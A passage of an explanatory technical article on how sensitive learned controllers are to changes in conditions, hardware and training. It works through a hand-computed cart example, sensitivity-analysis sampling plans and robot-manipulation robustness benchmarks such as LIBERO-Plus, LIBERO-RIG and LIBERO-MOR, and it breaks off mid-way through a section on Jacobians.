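# Sensitivity of learned controllers to changes in their design space, and what it means for the reliability of cyber-physical systems

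## What sensitivity and reliability mean for a learned controller

A cyber-physical system joins a physical process to computers that measure it and act on it. Examples include drones, medical devices, power grids, chemical plants and driver assistance in cars. Engineers call the physical part the plant. Sensors measure the plant, a controller turns the measurements into commands, and actuators such as motors and valves carry out the commands. Each command changes the plant, which changes the next measurement, so the plant and controller form a closed loop.

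Traditionally, an engineer writes the controller as an explicit rule. One very common rule, proportional-integral-derivative control, computes the command from the present error, its accumulated past and its current trend. A learned controller, also called a policy, replaces this rule with a trained model, usually a neural network. Part of the appeal is that reinforcement learning doesn't need an explicit model of the plant, while conventional methods often do, as Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) point out in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. But in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) trained learned controllers for nine industrial systems, including a lane-keeping assistant, a chemical reactor and a rocket landing, and found that they did not always beat the conventional controllers they replaced.

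Some learned controllers already do routine work. Operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The control-systems vendor Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner would formally adopt a learned controller for the column after a field test of almost a year, and Yokogawa later reported that the controller was still running. A learned controller has also pointed the InnoCube nanosatellite, launched in January 2025, which *LeLaR* (2025) describes as the first demonstration of its kind in space. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands, but these commands often go to conventional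 low-level controllers that handle tracking and contact, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes. The learned part may therefore be only one layer of the control loop.

### How training ties a controller to its conditions

Engineers make learned controllers in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record demonstrations by a person or another controller and train the network to reproduce the demonstrator's command for each measurement. In reinforcement learning, the network controls a plant by trial and error while a program scores the results with a reward and adjusts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to favour commands that scored better. Some robots combine the two. The same *Physical AI* survey cites HumanPlus, which runs imitation-learned skills together with a body controller trained in simulation.

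Trial and error on a real plant is slow and sometimes dangerous, so most of it happens in a simulator. The satellite's developers at the University of Würzburg (2024) trained their network with a simulated satellite on the ground before uploading it. The team at the chemical plant first built a simulator from plant data. Reinforcement learning therefore still relies on a plant model, the one in the simulator, although it was supposed to work without one.

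Training fits a controller's weights to the conditions that occurred in training. A demonstration reflects the body that performed it, so a robot with different arms needs its own practice. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), warns that a learned model of a machine's dynamics may improve tracking in familiar conditions but extrapolate poorly after a change of payload or surface. When training uses a simulator, the reward cannot penalise effects that the simulator leaves out.

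*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) shows how much the choice of training model can matter. Xu and Tran trained two small networks to balance a pendulum upright on a motor-driven cart, using the same network design and algorithm for both. They trained one on a detailed model of their rig and the other on a simplified linear model that ignored friction. A run failed if the cart strayed more than 0.2 metres from the centre of the track or the pendulum leaned more than 0.2 radians. Both controllers balanced the pendulum in simulation. On the real rig, the controller from the simplified model failed in three runs out of five, and in the other two the cart shook back and forth without settling. The controller from the detailed model kept the pendulum up even when the experimenters tapped it about 14 degrees off vertical.

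Five runs are few, so Xu and Tran also simulated the detailed model from 80,979 starting states. The controller trained on that model stabilised the pendulum from 57 percent of them, and the one trained on the simplified model did so from 20 percent. These figures are enough to rank the two controllers, but not to estimate how often either would succeed in use, because Xu and Tran searched outwards from starting states they already knew to work.

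### The design space and its three parts

In design automation, "design space" usually means a set of candidate systems. *Temporal Property-driven Design Space Exploration with Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), for instance, encodes a candidate as six choices with ten levels each, which gives a million designs. The term must be broader for a learned controller, because training fixes conditions as well as components. The controller's design space is the set of conditions and choices that its makers designed it for. The nominal point is the combination they assumed, and a deviation is a change from that point, scaled so that a kilogram of payload and a degree of camera tilt are comparable.

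Standard notation shows where deviations get in. At each time step a plant in state x receives a command u and a disturbance w, and moves to

next x = f(x, u, w).

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025) adds a measurement y = h(x, v), where v is sensor noise. A controller that acts directly on the measurement returns u = π(y), and its behaviour depends on the trained weights in π.

Inputs and surroundings, such as wind, glare, sensor noise or a cart that begins near the end of its track, enter through w, v and the starting state. Plant and hardware parameters are part of f and h, and they change after delivery. Bulusu mentions drones whose inertia changes with payload and battery charge, industrial pumps and valves that wear, and controllers that lose stability when the sampling frequency changes. To account for such changes, *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*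 (2026) lets f evolve over time.

The remaining part, which is easy to overlook, is the controller's own build, including its weights, architecture, training data and the numerical precision of the chip that runs it. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, list environmental disturbances, internal changes such as a vehicle's mass, sensor errors and actuator errors. These all act on the system around the policy π, which stays fixed. But controllers trained for the same job on almost the same data can also differ from each other. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) measures this difference by replacing a single training sample and comparing the resulting controllers. As the number of samples N rose from 25 to 1,000, the effect of one replacement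 on the controller shrank roughly as 1/N, and its effect on the closed-loop state after 40 steps declined in the same way. That rate matches the theory of regularised kernel methods, a comparatively well-behaved family of learners, and may not hold for a deep network trained by trial and error.

### A cart that can be worked out by hand

A much simpler cart than Xu and Tran's, with no pendulum, is enough to make the remaining terms concrete. Its position x, in metres, is zero at the centre of the track, and it moves by

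next x = 1.1x − b·π(x + e).

The factor 1.1 makes the plant unstable. Without control, the cart ends each step 10 percent farther from the centre than it began, as if the track sloped down on both sides. The actuator gain b is how strongly the motor carries out a command, and is nominally 1. The sensor offset e is a constant error in the measured position, nominally 0.05, so the reading is 5 centimetres too high. The controller must keep |x| within 0.3. The example omits the cart's velocity to keep the arithmetic short.

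The controller π is a small network of rectified linear units. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Adding several of them together gives a function made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a unit switches on. Xu and Tran's controller is a function of this type, with four measurements going in and two layers of 36 and 10 units. The cart needs only four units:

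π(y) = 0.3·ReLU(y) − 0.3·ReLU(−y) + 0.6·ReLU(y − 0.25) − 0.6·ReLU(−y − 0.25).

For readings within ±0.25, the last two units stay at zero and the output is 0.3y, so π(0) = 0. Outside that range, one of the two units switches on and raises the slope by 0.6 to 0.9. The output is then 0.9y − 0.15 for readings above 0.25 and 0.9y + 0.15 for readings below −0.25. The controller therefore pushes gently near the centre and firmly towards the ends.

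With the motor off, a cart at 0.25 moves to 0.275 and then to 0.3025, which is over the limit. Starting closer to the centre only delays this, and from 1 centimetre out the cart crosses the limit at step 36. With the controller on and everything at its nominal value, a cart starting at 0.25 moves as follows.

| Step | Position x | Reading x + e | Command π(x + e) | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
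| 0 | 0.2500 | 0.3000 | 0.1200 | 0.1550 |
| 1 | 0.1550 | 0.2050 | 0.0615 | 0.1090 |
| 2 | 0.1090 | 0.1590 | 0.0477 | 0.0722 |
| 3 | 0.0722 | 0.1222 | 0.0367 | 0.0428 |

After the first step the reading lies within ±0.25, and the loop reduces to next x = 0.8x − 0.015. The cart approaches the position that this rule leaves unchanged, −0.015/0.2 = −0.075, so it settles 7.5 centimetres off centre. This offset is larger than the 5-centimetre sensor error that caused it, but well inside the limit.

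### Sensitivity, tolerance and reliability

If the sensor offset grows from 0.05 to 0.06, the command at any given position near the centre changes by 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. The ratio of the change in command to the change in offset, 0.3, is the sensitivity of the network's output. The largest sensitivity over a region is the Lipschitz constant for that region. For this network, it is 0.9 over the whole track and 0.3 over the middle alone.

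The cart's resting place shifts by more than that, from −0.075 to −0.090, so the sensitivity of the trajectory at rest is 1.5 metres per metre of offset, five times the slope of the network. The trajectory is more sensitive because the feedback loop carries the effect of each slightly wrong command into the next step. Trajectory sensitivity therefore depends on both the plant and the controller. Xu and Tran ranked twelve physical parameters of their rig by their influence on the closed loop, and the ranking changed with the controller. Pendulum length ranked first with one controller and sixth with the other, on the same simulated plant. Friction on the cart, which the simplified model had ignored, ranked fifth with the controller that failed in the laboratory and ninth with the one that worked. They suspect that this friction was a main cause of the failures.

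An engineer also needs the requirement margin, because neither sensitivity takes into account what the cart is supposed to do. The margin is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when it breaks it. For the cart, it is the smallest value of 0.3 − |x| during the run. The run in the table has a margin of 0.05, because |x| is largest at the start, where it is 0.25. The tolerance is the set of deviations under which the closed loop still meets its requirement. The edge of that set, where the margin reaches zero, is the failure boundary. With b at 1, the cart comes to rest at −1.5e for an offset e, so its tolerance to offsets alone runs from −0.2 to 0.2 for any start within the limit.

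Reliability is the probability that the system meets its requirement for a stated time under a stated operating distribution, which describes how often each condition occurs in actual use. For example, two factories might run identical carts. One recalibrates the sensors every week, and the offset never exceeds 0.1. The other never recalibrates them, so the offset passes 0.2 within a year and every cart fails. Both fleets have the same network, trajectory sensitivity and tolerance, but their reliability is very different because their sensor offsets are different.

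*Soft Computing Techniques for Dependable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) defines reliability as "continuity of correct service", without quantifying it. Power engineers do quantify it, usually as a probability of losing load, according to *On the Definition of Cyber-Physical Resilience in Power Systems* (2015). In *Assessing Robustness in Data-Driven Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schmidt, Plambeck and Fey use reliability to mean operation without internal failure, and robustness to cover external problems. That division suits a gearbox better than a learned controller, whose weights can stay intact while operating conditions change. It helps to use Bulusu's terms, in which a fault is a deviation in a signal, an error is the resulting mistake in the estimated state, and a failure occurs only when the errors lead the system to break a critical requirement. By these definitions, the cart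 at its nominal point has a permanent fault and a permanent error but no failure.

### What engineers mean by robustness

In most of the literature, "robustness" covers almost everything described in the previous paragraphs. *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2013) mentions a review that sorted more than 9,000 papers on software robustness alone. A seminar documented in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) divided the subject into input-output robustness and robustness to system parameters, real-time implementation, unpredictable environments and faults. Its organisers conceded that the disciplines had no shared notion of robustness. This disagreement matters in practice because whether a machine counts as robust depends on the definition.

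Control theorists usually start from stability. Rungger and Tabuada require that bounded disturbances have bounded effects and that the effect of a temporary disturbance dies out. The cart meets both conditions near the centre of its track. An extra offset d moves its resting place by 1.5d, and once that offset is gone, the remaining gap shrinks by a fifth at every step. Schmidt and colleagues set out three further forms. One allows the output to change by no more than a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1 centimetre the cart fails, since an extra centimetre of offset shifts it by 1.5 centimetres, although it still rests 21 centimetres inside its limit. Another allows a change in proportion to the disturbance, and the cart passes with a factor of 1.5. The last measures the smallest disturbance that breaks the chosen criterion. For the ±0.3 limit, this is an extra offset of 0.15, which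 raises the offset from 0.05 to the boundary at 0.2.

In reinforcement learning, a controller is robust if it keeps earning the desired reward under disturbance. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that a reward is a poor substitute for a requirement such as stopping within three seconds. They instead define robustness as the largest set of deviations under which every possible trajectory meets a formally stated requirement. In their example, a controller balances a simulated pole when each push has a force of 10 but drops it when the force is 20. A year later, the same group called nearly the same definition "tolerance", which is a better term because it has fewer other meanings. A deviation falls outside the tolerance if even one possible trajectory violates the requirement, however unlikely that trajectory is.

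"Robustness" has two more uses that can mislead a reader. Researchers who write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, often use it for the requirement margin of a single run, as Song and colleagues do. *A framework to measure the robustness of programs in the unpredictable environment* (2021) treats "reliability" as a kind of robustness against the environment, while its companion *RobTL* (2022) defines robustness through distances between behaviours at different moments. An assessor who reads that a controller is robust should ask what changed, by how much, and which criterion still held. Even a precise answer does not necessarily give a reliability. For example, an engineer using classical robust control can certify a limit on how far the loop amplifies a disturbance, but the Shanghai monograph cautions that such a limit is not a probability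 of success in an arbitrary environment.

Schmidt and colleagues also warn that increasing robustness often makes a controller less responsive. In the extreme case, a network that returns zero for every reading has an output sensitivity of zero, the lowest possible, but the cart runs off the track from any start except the exact centre. A more moderate change, doubling the middle slope from 0.3 to 0.6, makes the network twice as sensitive but lowers the trajectory sensitivity from 1.5 to 1.2 and widens the tolerance to offsets from 0.2 to 0.25. The wider tolerance makes the cart more reliable only if offsets between 0.2 and 0.25 occur. Anyone who builds or approves such a system therefore has to establish when low sensitivity makes it reliable.

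## Choosing which changes to test, and testing across them

Before measuring sensitivity, an engineer has to decide which changes to test. The engineer starts by listing the factors, which are the quantities that may deviate from their nominal values in use. Going through the three parts of the design space helps to make the list complete. For the cart, the list might contain the starting position, the sensor offset e, the actuator gain b and the numerical precision of the chip that runs the network. A robot arm with two cameras has many more factors, including the lens, the camera bracket and the delay between command and motion.

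Each factor then needs a range of values to test. Data sheets give the accuracy and drift of a sensor or motor that is working as specified. Maintenance limits show how far a part may wear before technicians replace or recalibrate it. Field logs record what happened in use, including events that specifications don't cover, such as someone knocking a camera loose and remounting it by eye. Where these sources disagree, testing the widest range is safer, because an unnecessary test wastes only time.

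To compare the factors, the engineer scales each one:

deviation = (value − nominal value) / (end of range − nominal value).

Suppose technicians recalibrate the cart's sensor when its offset reaches 0.10, and replace the motor when wear has halved its gain. An offset of 0.05 then has deviation 0, while an offset of 0.10 and a gain of 0.5 each have deviation 1. The two factors can now be compared, but only relative to their ranges. If the engineer allowed the gain to fall further, gain would look more influential even though the cart had not changed.

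Most test plans divide the range into a few severity levels. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets them by physical size, for example a camera turned by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 25 degrees. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts its test cases into five levels by how often four existing models succeeded at them. Physical sizes are more useful for judging reliability because an engineer can look them up in a maintenance log. The first level should be small enough for the controller to pass, so that the series includes levels on both sides of the point where failures begin.

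The task must also remain possible. If a moved camera no longer shows the object, a failure is little evidence about the controller. Cui and colleagues found this problem in 5 percent of their episodes (single attempts at a task) with altered cameras. They first planned to drop any condition that a simple scripted controller could not solve, but at least one learned model solved 29 of the 30 conditions this rule rejected. Dropping them would have raised the scores, most of all for the least robust models, so they kept every condition and published the checks separately.

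### Pairing trials, and running enough of them

Each trial with a change should have a matching trial without it, using the same task, starting state and random seed. Some starting states are harder than others, and pairing keeps that difference from being mistaken for an effect of the change.

Even so, a measured success rate is uncertain. With a true rate p and n independent trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95 percent of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a rate of 0.93 over 500 trials, that margin is 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07/500), or about ±0.022. A controller that scores 93 percent may therefore have a true success rate of 91 or 95 percent.

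Suppose the change lowers the success rate from 93 to 87 percent because 40 of the 500 trials succeed only without it and 10 succeed only with it. If the two sets of trials were unrelated, the uncertainty in this 6-point drop would be ±3.7 points. Pairing the trials reduces it to ±2.7 points, because only the 50 trials whose result changed add to the uncertainty.

The formula understates uncertainty when trials resemble each other. A robot that can't grip a particular mug will fail in most of 50 attempts to pick it up, so those attempts are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. For one average over 168,000 episodes, Cui and colleagues obtained a 95 percent interval of 76.5 to 76.9 percent when they treated episodes as independent. The interval was about twelve times wider, 74.2 to 78.9 percent, when they treated whole tasks as the independent units.

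### Three sampling plans

The simplest plan changes one factor at a time and holds the others at their nominal values. With k factors at five levels each, it needs 5k + 1 runs, or 56 for 11 factors. The results are easy to interpret because any loss beyond sampling error comes from the factor that changed. But the plan never tests combinations, so it can't detect interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another.

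The cart has such an interaction. At its nominal point, it rests 7.5 centimetres from the centre. Either doubling the offset to 0.10 or halving the gain moves the resting place to 15 centimetres. With both changes, the loop becomes next x = 0.95x − 0.015, and the cart settles at −0.015/0.05 = −0.30, which is 30 centimetres from the centre and exactly on its limit. Adding the two separate increases would predict only 22.5 centimetres. With the gain halved, the motor pulls less firmly towards the centre, so the same extra offset pushes the cart farther out.

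A plan that the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991 detects interactions at moderate cost. It starts from a random combination of deviations and moves the factors one after another, each by a step Δ, without moving them back. Every move gives an elementary effect,

effect of factor i = (output after the move − output before it) / Δ.

One such path needs k + 1 runs and gives one effect per factor. Repeating it from r random starts takes r(k + 1) runs, which is 240 for 11 factors and r = 20. The factors are then ranked by mean absolute effect. A wide spread in a factor's effects means that its effect varies across the design space, either because the factor interacts with another or because the response to it is curved. In the cart, for example, the offset interacts with the gain, so a full step in the offset adds 7.5 centimetres at normal gain and 15 centimetres at half gain.

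Variance indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the variation in the output each factor accounts for. Let all factors X vary at random over their ranges, and let Y be the output. The first-order index of factor i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To compute it, fix Xᵢ, average the output over all the other factors, and see how much this average varies as Xᵢ changes. The total index is

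Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all factors except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

which also counts every interaction that involves Xᵢ. The gap between Tᵢ and Sᵢ is the share due to interactions.

If the cart's two factors each take their nominal and their worst value equally often, the four resting distances are 7.5, 15, 15 and 30 centimetres, with a variance of 66.8. Averaged over the gain, the distance is 11.25 centimetres for the small offset and 22.5 for the large one, with a variance of 31.6. The offset's first-order index is therefore 31.6/66.8 = 0.47. The gain has the same first-order index, and both total indices are 0.53. The interaction accounts for only 5 percent of the variance but takes up the last 7.5 centimetres of margin, so a small interaction index doesn't show that combinations are safe.

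The usual estimation method draws two sets of N random points. For each of the k factors, it then copies the first set and replaces only that factor's values with those from the second. This takes N(k + 2) runs.

| Plan | Runs | For 11 factors | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, five levels | 5k + 1 | 56 | Loss at each level of each factor | All interactions |
| Morris, r = 20 | r(k + 1) | 240 | Ranking, with a warning where effects vary | Which factors interact |
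| Sobol, N = 1,000 | N(k + 2) | 13,000 | Share of variance, alone and in total | Direction of effects, rare failures |

If the output is a success rate, each of these runs is a batch of trials. At 500 trials per batch, the three plans need 28,000, 120,000 and 6.5 million trials, so it makes sense to screen with Morris's plan first and compute Sobol indices only for the factors that matter. Using the requirement margin as the output also reduces the number of trials, because a single run of a repeatable simulation gives its exact value.

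Another way to save runs is to fit a fast approximate model, called a surrogate, to a limited number of simulations. *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) fitted a surrogate to 2,000 simulated wheel designs and then sampled it at 40,000 points. The surrogate explained 93 percent of the variance in held-out designs, so interaction shares of a few percent would be hard to trust. The most influential factor, the wheel's radius, had its best value in the middle of its range, which a Sobol index alone cannot show. Mäkelburg, Schwabe and Acosta (2026), in *Estimating Inconsistency Response Surfaces under Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical System Development*, point out that noise in the estimates used to fit a surrogate also limits its accuracy. They estimated each probability from 1,000 random samples, which leaves a standard error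 of up to 0.016.

The number of runs also grows with the number of factors. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) applies a variant that takes N(2k + 2) runs to a simplified reactor model with more than 500 adjustable parameters. That is over 1,000 runs for every unit of N, which is feasible only with a fast model. Where a simulation provides derivatives, averaging them over the factors' ranges takes less computation and gives upper bounds on Sobol indices. Xu and Tran ranked their pendulum's parameters this way, as did *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026).

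### Changing the scene

The largest published tests of learned controllers mostly change one factor at a time. Many build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The vision-language-action models tested on these tasks often take the arm's pose as input, along with the images and the instruction. The best open models complete 93 to 98 percent of the standard episodes.

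Fei and colleagues created 10,030 variants of these tasks by changing the camera view, the arm's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects. Ten models had success rates between 15.6 and 69.6 percent on these variants. Changing the camera view or starting pose reduced success the most, and pairs of changes reduced it more than expected from their separate effects. Rewording the instruction had comparatively little effect, but one model had low sensitivity to wording because it ignored the instruction. It did about as well on a whole group of tasks when it received no instruction, and its success fell almost to zero when the researchers named a different target object.

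Several later models beat the earlier best score on the same variants without having trained on them, though *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a slightly lower 69.2 percent. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 72.6 percent, *PLaW-VLA* (2026) 72.7 percent, and *RoboSeed* (2026) 80.0 percent for a model called ABot-M0. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1 percent for a model that also receives a structured demonstration of the task. The demonstration helped greatly when the camera moved but hardly at all when the objects did, because the positions it described were then wrong.

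These averages can hide opposite weaknesses. PLaW-VLA scores 3 points higher overall than OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the original ten. With a changed starting pose, PLaW-VLA succeeds in 73.5 percent of trials, against 31.9 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. But with a changed camera, it succeeds in 41.5 percent, against 56.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT would therefore be the better choice for a workshop where people often bump into the cameras, despite its lower average.

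### Faults the camera can and cannot see

LIBERO-RIG, from October 2026, keeps the tasks fixed and changes only the robot's hardware and setup. Cui and colleagues tested nine models on 11 factors at five levels, in 881,500 episodes. They call a fault observable if it changes at least one camera image while the arm and the objects stay still. A latent fault leaves every such image unchanged and acts only through the arm's motion or its reported pose. A model could in principle detect an observable fault from the first image, but it can detect most latent faults only after the arm misses.

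| Factor | Visible in images? | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Success at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position (arc, distance) | Yes | 5°, 1.05× | 20°, 1.2× | 50°, 1.6× | 44.8% |
| Camera orientation | Yes | 2° | 10° | 25° | 59.6% |
| Position of the robot's base | Yes | 1 cm, 2° | 5 cm, 10° | 15 cm, 25° | 69.2% |
| Camera-to-arm calibration | No | 2° | 10° | 25° | 75.2% |
| Camera field of view | Yes | ±2° | ±8° | ±18° | 77.7% |
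| Control rate (normally 20 Hz) | No | 25 Hz | 50 Hz | 100 Hz | 78.6% |
| Table height | Yes | ±1 cm | ±4 cm | ±10 cm | 84.6% |
| Size of gripper pads | Only close up | ±5% | ±15% | ±25% | 84.6% |
| Wrist-camera mount | Yes | 1°, 2 mm | 4°, 10 mm | 15°, 30 mm | 89.0% |
| Actuator gain | No | ±5% | ±20% | ±50% | 90.8% |
| Noise in the reported arm pose | No | 2 mm, 0.5° | 10 mm, 2° | 50 mm, 8° | 93.1% |

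The eight models that ran all four groups of tasks succeeded in an average of 93.2 percent of episodes without any change. Averaged over all factors, their success rate fell to 91.4 percent at level 1, 76.7 percent at level 3 and 50.9 percent at level 5. Only the level 1 rate was within 5 percent of the unchanged rate.

Changes in camera position reduced performance the most at level 3, but not mainly because objects were out of view. At level 4, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 23 percent on one group of tasks even though every object needed for the tasks was still visible.

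A calibration fault rotates each command, so the arm moves in a slightly wrong direction. With a rotation of 25 degrees, average success was 27.9 percent, the lowest for any factor at that level. The tasks were still solvable, since recorded human demonstrations succeeded about as often as before once the researchers rotated the recorded commands back to cancel the fault.

One model, X-VLA, was almost unaffected by this fault, averaging 96.8 percent with it and 97.6 percent without it. X-VLA gives absolute commands, such as "go to this point", while the others give relative ones, such as "move 2 centimetres left". Cui and colleagues suggest that an absolute target lets the arm keep reducing the remaining distance even if each movement is somewhat off, while the errors of relative commands can add up. But X-VLA averaged only 29.5 percent with a repositioned camera, and it was affected most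 by noise in the reported pose, which it uses to set its targets. The models also differ in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the command type.

The researchers had recorded a prediction that the control rate would matter little, but at 5 Hz (level 4) average success was 15.3 percent. At the normal rate, the arm completes only about 17 percent of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so the models have learned to request larger movements than they need. At 5 Hz the arm completes about 64 percent and overshoots. OpenVLA-OFT also sends eight commands each time it observes the scene, so at 5 Hz it works from old images. Restoring the normal time between observations raised its success from 10 to 80 percent of its rate under unchanged conditions. Even factors that seem harmless are therefore worth testing.

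Training on changed images helped only with the faults it covered. Fei and colleagues had trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with altered scenes, which raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. In LIBERO-RIG, this version averaged 78.7 percent with a repositioned camera, against 59.0 percent for the ordinary version. It also did better with a turned camera or a different lens. The two versions scored within 2 points of each other on everything else, including the calibration fault and the wrist camera.

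Training can make a controller much more robust to camera changes. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of images showing the same simulated moment from two viewpoints, and penalised any difference between the resulting commands. The model succeeded in 87.2 percent of the LIBERO-Plus camera tests, compared with 79.8 percent after training on the same images without the penalty and 16.8 percent after training with a fixed camera. When they mismatched the pairs, success fell to 25.8 percent, so the benefit didn't come from smoothing the network in general. They blanked out the wrist camera throughout, so these scores can't be compared with others on LIBERO-Plus.

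### Testing the whole pipeline

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) covers a wider range of faults, with 22 changes that affect images, instructions, the reported state of the arm, the execution of commands, and the objects. It tests seven models at three levels of each change and compares every run with a matching run without the change, for 93,800 runs in all. The models' success rates fell from 79–97 percent to 40–63 percent. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95.0 percent without changes but 57.4 and 49.7 percent, respectively, with them, so the standard score did not reveal this difference.

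Covering part of the camera image did the most harm, leaving the models with an average of 33 percent of their original success rate. Other changes affected some models much more than others. Adding an irrelevant clause to the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT with almost no successes even at the mildest level, while five of the seven models kept at least 60 percent of their original success rate.

Delayed commands hurt every model. Cui and colleagues had found the same in a pilot test, where a delay of 0.4 seconds took OpenVLA-OFT from 97 percent to 1 percent. They left delay out of LIBERO-RIG because software around the model can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle and then planning again. That is reasonable when comparing models, but an assessor of a complete system should still test delay, with that software in place.

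The size of the losses in LIBERO-MOR may not be reliable. The model π0.5 scored 97 percent without changes, but the mildest level of every change, even slight image compression, lowered its score by at least 21 points. With one extra object on the table it scored 75.5 percent, and with five it scored 93 percent. A loss that appears at the mildest level and then shrinks as the change grows probably has a cause other than the change itself. Chen and colleagues stopped runs after 220 steps, which could cut short the ten longest tasks. If this happened only in the changed runs, it would explain a loss of about a quarter. But they describe the same limit for the unchanged runs, and it would not explain the score of 93 percent. The differences between models and between levels are therefore more informative than the overall drop.

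### Why two tests disagree about the same noise

The two benchmarks give contradictory results for noise in the reported pose of the arm's hand. This noise was the least harmful factor in LIBERO-RIG and the second most harmful in LIBERO-MOR. Both tested the same published version of OpenVLA-OFT. With a typical position error of 5 centimetres, it succeeded in 94.7 percent of episodes in LIBERO-RIG and 11.5 percent in LIBERO-MOR.

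The larger rotation in LIBERO-MOR at that level, 15 degrees against 8, doesn't explain the contradiction with LIBERO-RIG, because the model scored 52 percent even at LIBERO-MOR's mildest level, where the changes of 1 centimetre and 5 degrees are both smaller than those at LIBERO-RIG's harshest level. Chance doesn't explain it either, because a score of 52 percent over 200 trials is uncertain by only about 7 points. Nor does the choice of models, since π0.5 shows the same contradiction. The step limit may lower all the scores in LIBERO-MOR, but OpenVLA-OFT still scored 57 percent under that limit with the strongest noise in its reported joint angles.

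The most likely cause is where the noise enters the loop. In LIBERO-RIG, only the learned model receives the false pose, while the low-level controller that moves the arm still reads the true one. When Cui and colleagues also fed the noise to that controller, with an error of 2 centimetres, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 47 percent of trials on one group of tasks, compared with 96 percent when only the model received the noise.

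Chen and colleagues describe their pose noise as a change to the model's input, but their results suggest it may also reach the arm by another route, such as the low-level controller or the software that translates the model's commands. Noise in the input alone should be as harmless as it was in LIBERO-RIG, especially for models that don't need the readings. When Chen and colleagues replaced the entire arm report with zeros, four of the seven models did about as well as when they lost only a tenth of the readings, yet the same four lost much of their success under pose noise. The paper reports no test that would settle this. The connecting software may also differ between LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG in other ways, since OpenVLA-OFT fell to 6.5 percent with zeros in LIBERO-MOR but did as well as ever with random or frozen readings in LIBERO-RIG.

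On a real robot, a biased joint sensor would send false readings to both the learned model and the low-level controller. The finding that the bias did no harm in LIBERO-RIG therefore understates the fault's effect, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. Reports of such tests should specify which components receive the false signal.

### What these tests leave out

Almost all of these results come from simulation. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, moved the cameras of a real arm around its base by 5, 10 and 15 degrees. The success rate of π0, an earlier version of π0.5, fell from 63.3 percent to 53.3, 39.3 and 16.0 percent. A version they trained to estimate the camera's position fell from 79.0 to 29.3 percent at 15 degrees. After a 10-degree change, the ordinary π0 kept 62 percent of its original success rate, compared with 84 percent in LIBERO-RIG. The simulated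 arm had a second camera on its wrist that did not move relative to the hand, which may explain part of the gap. Still, engineers should not assume that a change that is harmless in simulation is harmless on the real machine.

Changing one factor at a time is also unlike most real accidents, which change several at once. A knock to a camera bracket, for example, alters the camera's position, orientation and calibration to the arm. Which factors can be tested depends on the equipment. *SEAR* (2026) uses LIBERO-RIG to test robots that run on generated program code, but omits the control rate because its software can't vary it.

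Finally, the severity levels don't reflect how often each change occurs. Cui and colleagues don't claim that any of their levels, even the two mildest, match measured drift. A camera bolted to a factory wall may turn by 2 degrees every month but never by 50. An average that weights both changes equally is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure the reliability of any particular robot.

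## Measuring how strongly the network responds to its input

A success rate describes the whole system under the tested conditions. An engineer who wants to know how accurate a sensor must be, or what happens between those conditions, can directly measure how sensitive the network's output is to its input. This takes only the trained weights, with no closed-loop runs, and some methods give a limit on this sensitivity that holds for every input in a region.

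### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

The Jacobian is a table of slopes. For a network that turns measurements y into commands u = π(y), the entry

Jᵢⱼ = ∂uᵢ/∂yⱼ

is the change in command i per unit of change in measurement j while the other measurements stay the same. A small change Δy therefore changes the commands by about J·Δy. Deep-learning software can compute J at any input with the same automatic differentiation that it uses in training.

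In a ReLU network, J depends only on which units are on. With one hidden layer,

J(y) = W₂ D(y) W₁,

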